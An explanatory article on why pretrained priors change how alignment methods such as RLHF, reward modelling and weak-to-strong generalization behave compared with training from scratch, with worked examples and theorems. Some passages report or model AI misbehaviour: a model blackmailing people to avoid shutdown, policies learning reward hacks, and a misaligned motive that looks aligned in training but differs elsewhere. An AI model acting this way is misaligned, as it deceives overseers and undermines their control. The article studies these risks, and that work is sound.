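# Why pretrained priors change how alignment methods behave compared with training from scratch

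## Pretraining, training from scratch and four ways the difference could matter

Pretraining means training a neural network on a large, general body of data, usually text, before training it for a particular purpose. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Developers now apply alignment methods, such as learning from human comparisons, mostly to pretrained models, but researchers first tried some of these methods on small networks without pretraining. How far results from one kind of network hold for the other depends on what pretraining contributes.

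A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights start at random values, so the output is noise at first. Training runs examples through the network, computes a measure of error called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training from scratch means that the training being studied starts from random weights, with no earlier stage.

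A language model's pretraining loss measures how poorly the network predicts text. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is high when the actual next token had a low probability. Training on this loss produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Given a question about chest pain, it may produce an answer, or five more questions in the style of a health forum. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

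Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the pretrained weights, and post-training is the usual name for all such training. Anthropic, an AI company, says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model it released in September 2026, on large, diverse datasets, then gave it substantial post-training towards the values in a written constitution. A pretrained prior is everything pretraining leaves in a model that affects how later training changes it. The word "prior" comes from statistics, where it means the probabilities one holds before seeing new data.

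### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody has a formula for good medical advice, but a doctor can often tell which of two answers is better. A reward model is a network that learns from many such comparisons to score any answer.

The usual way to fit one rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the loss from the assumption that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, gives

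$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

This is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, applied to the difference between the two scores.

For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),$$

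where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.

Suppose a person asks whether leftover antibiotics will clear up a cold. Answer A is no, with the reason (colds are viral) and a list of symptoms that call for a doctor. Answer B is a confident yes. A half-trained reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is σ(−0.8), or about 0.31. The judge picks A, so the loss is −ln 0.31, about 1.17. The update raises A's score and lowers B's. If the scores later reach 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, the predicted chance rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between them.

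Human judges disagree, which is one reason to predict probabilities instead of verdicts. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT, and found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Each labeler ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built theirs from GPT-2, a pretrained model with 774 million parameters, because the reward model "needs to understand language". Only the last layer, a weighted sum of 1,280 numbers, started with random weights.

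### Training a policy under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model, called the policy, to score well on a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues set out the pipeline that became standard. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, some written by labelers and some from customers. Then they fitted a reward model to rankings on 33,000 prompts. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. In this step, the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

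Left unchecked, this process finds strings that score well and make no sense. RLHF therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues wrote the adjusted reward as

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the price. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the name KL penalty. If training has made some answer 20 times likelier than it was at the start, the log ratio is about 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points of reward. The best possible policy under this penalty is the starting distribution with its probabilities reweighted by reward.

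Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style experiments, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the labelers judged only whether a story's continuation was cheerful or vivid. That works only because GPT-2 already wrote coherent text. The same penalty on a network with random weights would keep the policy's output close to noise.

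### The same loss from two starting points

The comparison method predates its use on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the same Bradley–Terry loss to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games, and the first clips that people compared came from a randomly initialized policy. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model. Lambert lists starting from a pretrained model among the key differences between RLHF for language models and ordinary reinforcement learning.

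The loss stayed the same, but almost everything around it changed. Comparing the published label counts doesn't show what effect this had, because the counts come from different tasks. Christiano and colleagues needed about 700 comparisons to nearly match training on the true reward in simulated robotics tasks such as running. Ziegler and colleagues needed about 5,000 to change GPT-2's style, for example by making its prose more cheerful.

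Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in the January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* that simple interventions steer current models very effectively. One example is agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something like blackmailing people to avoid shutdown. Some supervised examples, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for reward modelling brought the measured rate to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. If these interventions work because of what the model learned in pretraining, experiments on models trained from random weights will make alignment methods look weaker than they are. Such experiments will also miss any failure that a model picks up from human text.

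### Four candidate mechanisms

Suppose we train a model to give honest medical advice, meaning that it states what the evidence supports and admits doubt where it exists. Pretraining could help in at least four ways, and each would lead us to expect different results.

**Available features.** A pretrained network may already compute the properties that a reward model needs. To score the answers about antibiotics, the reward model must represent that the text concerns a cold, that colds are viral and that one answer is much too confident. If the pretrained network's activations already carry this information, fine-tuning only has to find and weight it. A network that starts from random weights has to learn all of it, including vocabulary, from comparisons that each supply at most one bit.

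The pretrained model should need fewer labels to reach a given accuracy, and its lead should shrink as labels become plentiful. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) tested something close to this by measuring how much data a network of the same size would need, trained from scratch, to match the loss of a pretrained network after fine-tuning. They found that pretraining in effect multiplies the fine-tuning dataset. But they measured prediction loss, and a reward model's accuracy need not follow it. The reduction in labels also seems to depend on the property being learned. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000, but in their summarization experiments, results on automatic measures kept improving with more data up to 60,000 labels.

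**Knowledge of human norms.** Pretraining may make a model more likely to interpret ambiguous data in some ways than in others. Suppose the honest answer is also the longer one in every labelled pair. The labels then fit "prefer honesty" and "prefer length" equally well, so something else must determine which preference the model learns. A model pretrained on a lot of human writing might learn to prefer honesty, because people often use that concept when they judge advice.

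The prediction here is about which rule the model learns, not how fast it learns. Two models could agree on every training pair but disagree when a short true answer is compared with a long false one. More labels with the same ambiguity would not remove this disagreement, though they should remove one caused only by differences in which features the models have available.

*My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023) is an early statement of the hopeful view that human moral concepts are in some sense "already there" in the model, so even noisy human feedback may generalize correctly. Anthropic likewise expects Claude to reason with human concepts unless something pushes it away from them, because people wrote so much of its training data. Both claims are expectations rather than measurements. The prior also may not favour the intended interpretation, since human writing contains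 plenty of quackery and flattery as well as honesty.

Starting from a pretrained model does not correct for bad labels. Ziegler and colleagues told their labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but did not tell them to penalize copying, and the resulting model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The model probably learned to copy from the labels. Copied text is quick to check, and the labelers even preferred the first three sentences of an article to summaries that people had written.

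A pretrained model may be able to understand and act on critique, principles and requests in ordinary language. A developer can write "admit it when the evidence is weak", have the model criticize and rewrite its own draft according to that principle, and then train it on the rewrite. A network with random weights can't do this because it hasn't learned what the sentence means or how to act on it.

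If this mechanism matters, written critique should have no effect below some level of ability and a growing effect above it. Replacing the principle with irrelevant text of the same length should remove the benefit. In 2023, Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that large language models had been favourable to alignment because they can understand natural language and know so much about humans. Anthropic's current practice relies on the same ability. In its January 2026 post *Claude’s new constitution*, the company reports using the constitution in training and expects that explaining the reasons behind it makes good values more likely.

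InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do the same tasks with more careful prompting, so the ability probably came from pretraining and fine-tuning made it easier to use.

**Starting behaviour.** Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy produces. If one answer in 20 is honest about the limits of the evidence, a batch of 64 will contain about three to reinforce, but if the rate is one in a million, more than 99.99% of batches will contain none. Researchers often use the term coverage for how often the starting model produces the desired answers, and *The Coverage Principle* (2025) treats it as pretraining's main contribution to post-training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes evidence consistent with this. After reinforcement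 learning, models beat their base models when each gets a few attempts at a problem, but the base models often catch up when both get many.

Training should fail if the policy never samples the wanted behaviour, however good the reward model is. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after a plateau of 40 steps, but one that started at about 0.5% never learned it. With partial credit for near misses, however, training could instil behaviour that had negligible probability at the start. A reward model's scores are also graded, so RLHF may suffer less from poor coverage than training on a strict pass or fail, provided that the scores rise as answers get closer to the wanted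 one.

A single model can show one of these mechanisms without another. For example, a base model's activations might contain features that separate true medical claims from false ones well, while its behaviour is still to write both in roughly the proportions of its training text.

### Separating pretraining from size and general ability

Pretrained models also tend to be larger than networks trained from scratch, and they have seen far more data and are better at nearly everything. Comparing a 2017 Atari network with a 2026 language model therefore changes size, data and ability all at once. We also can't measure the effect of size separately and subtract it, because Hernandez and colleagues found that the benefit of pretraining grows with the number of parameters.

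The confound also affects careful work. In the film quotation experiment, the model that succeeded had 7 billion parameters and the one that failed had 1.7 billion, so size could explain the difference as well as starting probability could. Clay and colleagues have better evidence from raising and lowering the quotation's probability in the same base model. The model succeeded quickly after extra training on the quotation and failed after training that reduced its probability to nearly zero.

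Trends across generations of models are even harder to interpret. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that, on several measures, models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. Better pretraining would produce that pattern, but so would greater general ability or better post-training.

The InstructGPT results separate the effect of model size from that of alignment training. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Both models were pretrained, however, so the comparison doesn't show what pretraining contributed. Labelers' preferences also don't measure honesty. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

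The cleanest design gives two networks the same architecture, labels and fine-tuning, but starts one from pretrained weights and the other from random ones. This design works poorly when the task is writing, because a network trained only on 30,000 comparisons may never produce a grammatical sentence, and it makes little sense to ask whether its medical advice is honest. Researchers can instead compare reward models, which only have to score text, or two pretrained models of equal general ability whose pretraining text differed.

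## What theory says about a model's starting point

Mathematical work on starting points mainly addresses two of the four mechanisms, starting behaviour and available features. The clearest result on starting behaviour is an exact formula that relates the final policy to the starting one when training uses a KL penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, RLHF maximizes the policy's average reward minus the KL penalty. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse the same objective. In the notation used above, it is

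$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\Big].$$

To find the policy that maximizes it, define a candidate by multiplying each starting probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The number $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Putting this in place of $r(y)$ cancels $\rho$ and leaves

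$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the one best policy.

Suppose a model can give three answers to the question about antibiotics and a cold. It starts with probability 0.90 on a confident yes, 0.09 on a flat no and 0.01 on a no with an explanation. The reward model scores only whether the answer is right, so it gives the yes 0 and both noes 1. With β at 0.25, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{4}$, about 54.6. The weights become 0.90, 4.91 and 0.55, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.14, 0.77 and 0.09.

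Training has reversed the model's view of antibiotics, but the flat no is still nine times as likely as the explained one. This holds for any β, because

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta},$$

and the exponential equals 1 when the rewards are equal. Lowering β to 0.1 cuts the wrong answer to about 0.0004 and leaves the 9:1 ratio alone. For the explained answer to draw level at β = 0.25, the reward model would have to score it 0.55 higher than the flat no.

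The formula also limits how much training can raise the probability of a rare answer. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.25, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of 54.6, so an answer that starts at one in a million ends at no more than one in 18,000. A network with random weights spreads its probability almost evenly over a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens, so any particular 20-token sentence starts far lower, at around $10^{-94}$.

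### Policy gradient without the penalty

The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the policy that perfect training would reach. It doesn't describe how training gets there, and it doesn't apply when β is zero. In July 2026, Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns, published a toy model of the β = 0 case.

The policy in this model chooses among three actions. Each action $i$ has an adjustable score $\theta_i$, and its probability is $p_i=e^{\theta_i}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$, a formula known as the softmax. Policy gradient methods move each score in the direction that raises the average reward $\bar r=\sum_j p_j r_j$. Raising $\theta_i$ slightly makes action $i$ likelier at the expense of all the others, and working out the effect on $\bar r$ gives

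$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial\theta_i}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

The update to an action is its probability times its advantage, which is how much its reward exceeds the current average. Two actions with the same reward have the same advantage, so the more likely one gets the larger update.

The antibiotics example now comes out differently. The average reward at the start is 0.10, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.9. The flat no gets an update of 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the explained no gets 0.009. If we follow the equation in very small steps until the wrong answer's probability drops to 0.14, where the penalized optimum left it, the good answers have probabilities of about 0.84 and 0.014. The ratio between them has grown from 9:1 to about 60:1. When the wrong answer reaches 0.01, the ratio is about 240:1, and it keeps growing without limit.

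Geodesic calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" and proves it for two actions, $i$ and $j$, that share the highest reward. The logarithm of their probability ratio, $p_i/p_j$, changes at the rate $(p_i-p_j)(r_{\max}-\bar r)$, which is positive as long as $i$ is likelier than $j$ and some probability remains on worse actions.

Real training estimates the gradient from a small group of sampled answers, so each update depends partly on chance. In groups of eight from the starting model above, 43% would contain no good answer and so produce no update, and 92% would not contain an explained no. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with two equally rewarded actions at equal probability ended with very different mixtures, depending on the first few samples. Larger groups and smaller steps reduced these differences.

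Geodesic also considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can always get the reward by using a hack, which skips the task itself. If the reward for success is 1, honest work averages 0.8 and the hack averages 1. When the model starts out equally likely to try either, it learns to hack. When the hack starts out rare enough, the model learns honest work first.

Suppose the policy starts with a 0.10 probability of honest work and a 0.01 probability of the hack, and otherwise fails. The average reward is 0.09, so honest work gets an update of 0.071 and the hack gets 0.009. Once honest work dominates, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the advantage of honest work shrinks toward zero, while the hack keeps an advantage of about 0.2. With enough further training, the policy moves to the hack. Geodesic notes that in this model the exact gradient always leads to the highest reward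 eventually. With sampled updates, even a start that looks safe under the exact gradient has some chance of sampling the hack early and learning it.

Without a KL penalty, a good starting point therefore only delays the hack, but with one, its effect is permanent. When the penalty coefficient β is 0.25, the hack's extra 0.2 of reward multiplies its odds against honest work by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, so honest work that starts ten times as likely as the hack ends about 4.5 times as likely. When β is 0.05, the multiplier is about 55, and the hack ends up more likely. How well a pretrained prior protects against reward hacking thus depends on the strength of the KL penalty.

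**Motives that do not affect the reward.** The same mathematics applies when a model could have different reasons for the same actions. In Geodesic's version, the policy is a mixture of three internal patterns: an ineffective one that mostly fails the task, an aligned one that completes it, and a misaligned one that behaves exactly like the aligned one in training but differently elsewhere. A pattern's reward is the average reward of the actions it produces, so the aligned and misaligned patterns receive equal reward. During training, whichever of these two was more likely at the start increases its lead over the other.

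Geodesic ran this experiment from three starting mixtures of an aligned and a misaligned pattern. The training curves were indistinguishable, but only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern behaved well outside training. A KL penalty preserves the starting ratio between answers, but it would not preserve the ratio between these two motives, because it depends only on outputs and both motives produce the same outputs during training.

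This makes the worry about ambiguous data precise. When the labels fit "prefer honesty" and "prefer length" equally well, a small difference in the starting model could decide which preference grows. The toy model doesn't explain where such a difference comes from, since its starting mixture is set by hand. A small difference in the behaviour each motive produces could also outweigh the starting mixture. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive, which sometimes defects, would produce the rewarded action less reliably than an honest one, so the honest motive might become dominant even if it starts out much weaker.

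These models have one task, three options and a separate score for each option, and Geodesic warns that they "definitely aren't proof" that language models will show the same effects. A language model uses the same weights to produce all its answers, so rewarding the flat no may also make the explained no more likely. The gap between them could then grow more slowly or even close. Geodesic's list of extensions to this model that nobody has yet worked out includes more actions, more tasks and other ways of parameterizing the policy.

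### When rewards barely vary

If almost every answer the model is likely to give earns the same reward, every advantage is close to zero and the model has little to learn from. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general form of this for any network that produces its tokens through a softmax. For a prompt $x$, let $V(x;\theta)$ be the average reward and $s(x;\theta)$ the standard deviation of the reward, both taken over the model's own answers. Then, for rewards between −1 and 1,

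$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,s(x;\theta)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer and $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's token scores are to its weights. As the standard deviation goes to zero, so does the gradient.

A model gets almost no gradient when its likely answers all earn the same reward, whether that reward is −0.9 or 0.3, even if a much better answer exists.

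Under the softmax model, large batches alone don't solve the problem of rare answers, because even reinforcement learning's exact gradient raises the score of a one-in-a-million answer by only about a millionth per unit of step size. Supervised fine-tuning on a demonstration raises the correct answer's score by $1-p$ per unit of step size, which is close to 1 when the answer's probability $p$ is small. For a simple linear model, Razin and colleagues proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the starting standard deviation, while supervised training needs time proportional to at most $\ln(1/s)$. When $s$ is 0.001, and ignoring constants, these bounds are a million and about seven.

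They checked this on small classifiers, where a computer can query the reward for every label and calculate the gradient exactly. They first trained networks from random weights on images or sentence pairs, giving each example several acceptable labels. They then rewarded only one label per example, which for some examples was outside the original set. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients. Supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward.

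In that experiment, the earlier training was the obstacle because it had removed the rewarded label from the network's likely answers. An untrained network choosing among ten digits would typically give each about a tenth of the probability, which is plenty for reinforcement learning to work with. A pretrained prior helps reinforcement learning when it puts probability on good answers, but it can do worse than no pretraining when it rules them out. An untrained network doesn't have this advantage in language, because the number of possible answers is astronomically large.

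Some prompts cause the same trouble for pretrained language models. On NarrativeQA, a reading comprehension dataset, the model often continued the passage instead of answering the question, so its likely outputs all scored about equally badly. A short supervised phase largely fixed this. Reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it got after the full supervised phase when that phase used only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps. The language models were GPT-2 and T5-base, both small even for 2024, and the rewards did not come from human comparisons.

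The 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues extends the result to reward models and includes the KL penalty. A perfectly accurate reward model, one that ranks every pair of answers correctly, might still give all the likely answers nearly the same score, say 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Training with it can then be arbitrarily slow. One experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and treated the scores of a separate high-quality reward model as the true reward. A perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the true reward more slowly than reward models that ranked only about 60 to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. However, long training on the less accurate models can eventually lower the true reward.

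Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be better than another for training some starting policies and worse for training others, even when all the policies start with the same average true reward. A reward model that works well on a pretrained policy could therefore be useless on a network with random weights, because it would give all of that network's outputs the same low score.

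### Learning a rule with and without the right features

Training a reward model poses a different problem from training a policy. The labels already identify the better answer, but the model must have a way to compute the difference.

If the correct score is a weighted sum of $k$ features that the network already computes, training only has to fit a linear head, a final layer that assigns a weight to each feature. With ordinary least squares and $n$ noisy labels, the error from estimating the weights is roughly $k/n$ times the noise variance, provided that $n$ is much larger than $k$. With 20 features, it takes about 2,000 labels to reduce this error to 1% of the noise variance. Fitting a weight to each of 50,000 raw inputs with the same precision would take about 5 million labels.

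That comparison still understates the difficulty of learning from raw inputs, because it assumes that some weighted sum of them gives the right score, and often none does. For example, suppose medical advice counts as honest if it is confident when the evidence is strong and tentative when the evidence is weak. If all four combinations of confidence and evidence are equally common, neither one alone predicts honesty. A network that already has a feature for whether confidence fits the evidence needs to learn only one weight. If the network instead has 1,000 separate yes-or-no properties, it has to find the right pair among 499,500, and no single property helps identify that pair.

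About 30 error-free labels on random examples would almost certainly be enough to rule out every wrong pair, since each label eliminates about half of those that remain. But a computer would have to check all the pairs to use the labels this way, and gradient descent doesn't do that. It follows the signal at the current weights, which is weak when the weights are random. Pretraining can help by starting the network where the signal is strong.

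### A theorem in which only a pretrained start works

Much of the theory on this point concerns weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model (the student) trains on labels from a weaker model (the teacher) and becomes more accurate than the teacher. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported this effect after fine-tuning strong pretrained models, including GPT-4, on labels from much weaker ones. The teacher stands in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than they are.

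In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether the student's pretraining is what makes this possible. They use a single-index model, in which the input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers and the correct label depends on it through one hidden direction $v_*$:

$$y=f(v_*\cdot x).$$

The student computes $f(w\cdot x)$, and training has to turn $w$ towards the correct direction, $v_*$. The teacher has the same form, but its direction is fixed and only partly aligned with $v_*$.

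Two assumptions make this task hard. First, $f$ has no linear or quadratic trend on average, as with $f(z)=z^3-3z$ when $z$ follows the standard bell curve. Second, the number of labels is limited to a fixed multiple of $d$, and training uses each label once.

A random direction in $d$ dimensions has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt d$ with $v_*$, or 0.01 when $d$ is 10,000. If $f$ had a linear trend, the average gradient would still pull $w$ fairly strongly towards $v_*$. For a function like $z^3-3z$ on inputs with no preferred direction, the pull scales with the square of the correlation, about 0.0001, and is much smaller than the noise from individual examples. Yao and colleagues adapt a 2025 theorem by Jones-McCormick and colleagues to show that, as $d$ grows, training leaves the expected distance between $w$ and $v_*$ unchanged. This happens even when the student trains on the true labels,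 so a randomly started student ends up worse than the weak teacher.

The analysis models pretraining with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the direction along which data varies most. The unlabelled inputs vary more along one direction than along any other, and the theorem assumes this direction is close to $v_*$. PCA can then start $w$ near the target, so the teacher's labels are needed only to determine which way $w$ should point along that direction.

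Close to $v_*$ the loss has a helpful shape. If $\mathcal L$ is the average loss on the teacher's labels, then

$$\nabla\mathcal L(w)\cdot(w-v_*)\ge\mu\|w-v_*\|^2-\phi\|w-v_*\|.$$

The term with $\mu$ pulls the student towards the truth, and the term with $\phi$ bounds how far the teacher's errors can push it the other way. The pull is guaranteed to be stronger while the distance to $v_*$ exceeds $\phi/\mu$. The student's error bound therefore falls at first, then levels off at a value that depends on the teacher's bias and the step size. In simulations, a student whose starting correlation with $v_*$ was 0.1 never beat the teacher, while students that started at 0.7 or above beat it quickly. With much longer training, their errors rose back towards the teacher's.

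The student and the teacher compute the same kind of function here, so the student's whole advantage lies in where it starts. That makes the theorem a clean demonstration of what a starting point can do. It also limits the conclusion. Yao and colleagues write that pretraining is "fundamentally necessary" for weak-to-strong generalization, but they chose the hardness condition to represent tasks that a network cannot learn from scratch. The theorem does not rule out a random start that succeeds with many more labels. It also gives no benefit to pretraining on data whose main direction has nothing to do with the task. (They report separately that the effect appears only partway through the pretraining of two language models.)

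### Theorems in which no pretraining is needed

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show the same effect without pretraining in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. They use two-layer networks whose bottom layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the top layer. The student has many more neurons than the teacher. It starts with its top layer at zero and trains only on the teacher's labels, but it can still become more accurate than the teacher if training stops early enough.

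Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, work out how large the gain can be. Any function in their setting is a sum of components, from smooth to rapidly varying. After time $t$, the student has copied a fraction $1-e^{-\psi t}$ of each component of the teacher's output, where the rate $\psi$ is larger for smoother components.

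Suppose the true function is a single component with $\psi=1$, and the teacher's random errors lie in components with $\psi=0.01$. At $t=10$, the student has copied more than 99.99% of the teacher's estimate of the true function but only 9.5% of its errors. Because the loss squares errors, the student has less than 1% of the teacher's loss from those errors. If training continued indefinitely, the student would copy the teacher completely and have the same error.

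The student's gain over the teacher has a limit, which is easy to derive when the true function has size 1 and a single component. The teacher's output is the best approximation its neurons allow, so if its squared error is $\varepsilon$, its output must equal $1-\varepsilon$ times the true function plus an unrelated error. A student that copied only the useful part would still fall short by $\varepsilon$, which gives a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. A teacher with an error of 0.01 could thus produce a student with an error of about 0.0001 at best. Medvedev and colleagues proved that, in general, the student's error is at least about the square of the teacher's. Their limit holds even when the features are pretrained, unless the top layer also starts from pretrained weights.

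Oliveira and Paquette show that early stopping can reach this limit, up to constant factors, for functions with a single component. Their proof assumes an infinitely wide student, unlimited labels from the teacher and an approximation, called Gaussian universality, that they check numerically but do not prove. For functions with several components, the best stopping time for one can be wrong for another, and the gain is sometimes smaller. If part of the true function is beyond the teacher's capacity, no stopping time gives more than a constant-factor improvement, because the student can filter out the teacher's random errors but can't supply knowledge the teacher lacks. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* adds that the gain can change how fast test error falls with scale.

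Random-feature networks never learn new features, so results about them don't show whether a network could learn features from a weak teacher's labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a network can do so in one artificial setting. Each example has three patches. Two contain easy or hard signals related to the label, and the third contains noise. The teacher is a linear network that does no better than a coin flip on examples with only hard signals. The student is a nonlinear network that starts from random weights.

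Many examples contain both an easy signal and a hard one. The teacher uses the easy signal to label these correctly, and the student can learn the hard signal from the same labels. The student can then classify examples that the teacher could only guess at. With plenty of data, the student's test error comes close to zero while it still disagrees with some of the teacher's labels. In experiments, training the student until it matched every label raised its test error back to about the teacher's level. Oh and colleagues use "pretrained weak model" to mean only a teacher that has already trained on true labels.

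The results fit together once we compare what each one assumes.

| Work | Student's start | Student's advantage over the teacher | What makes the task easy or hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Random, or a direction found by PCA | Only its starting point | No linear or quadratic trend, and labels proportional to the input's dimension |
| Medvedev and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette | Top layer at zero, on fixed random features | More neurons | The random features can already express the target, and training stops early |
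| Oh and colleagues | Random | It can compute nonlinear functions | The signals appear whole in single patches, often an easy one beside a hard one |

In the random-feature networks, training the top layer is a linear problem, so there is no bad starting region where training could get stuck. The targets can be complicated, but complicated targets require more neurons and more data. For a target of degree 2 in 1,000 dimensions, Oliveira and Paquette's teacher needs more than about a million neurons before its error becomes small, and the student then gets unlimited labels. Yao and colleagues allow only a fixed multiple of 1,000 labels in the same dimension. In the setting of Oh and colleagues, gradient descent can detect the signals from a random start, which the hardness condition of Yao and colleagues rules out.

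Whether pretraining is necessary therefore depends on how hard the target is for gradient descent to find with the available labels. Nobody has measured how hard human values are to find this way. If honesty resembles the hidden direction studied by Yao and colleagues, experiments that start from random weights will fail for reasons that pretraining removes. If it is more like a hard signal that often occurs alongside an easy one, a network could learn it from scratch given the right examples.

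None of these mathematical models contains language. Their inputs are random vectors, points on a sphere or artificial patches, and the answers in the reinforcement learning models are options with assigned probabilities and rewards. A written principle has no meaning in any of them, so they cannot show what a language model gains from understanding one.

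## Alignment methods tested on networks with no pretraining

Four experiments that introduced ideas in alignment between 2017 and 2021 used neither language nor pretrained networks. Three tested ways to supervise an AI system: comparing clips of its behaviour, having two systems argue in front of a judge, and breaking hard questions into easier ones. The fourth showed agents learning the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers have since tried the same ideas, or close variants, on pretrained language models, so we can check how well the small experiments predicted the results.

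### Human preferences in robotics and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model at the same time, both from random weights, while people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games, and as good as the true reward on some |
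| A hopping robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the game |

The last three behaviours had no existing reward function, and the backflips took less than an hour of a person's time.

The Atari results were uneven. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, it did better than an agent trained on the true score. Random play rarely overtakes another car, so the true score provided little to learn from, but people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. This partly made up for the agent's lack of useful starting behaviour.

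The networks could not have contained knowledge of human norms or an understanding of instructions, because they received only observations and the contractors' choices. Only the contractors read the short description of each task. The robotics tasks supplied useful features, since the true reward was a quadratic function of the numbers the simulator gave the network. In the Atari games, the reward model received raw pixels instead. The games needed about eight times as many comparisons, which fits the theory about available features, although they were also harder in other ways.

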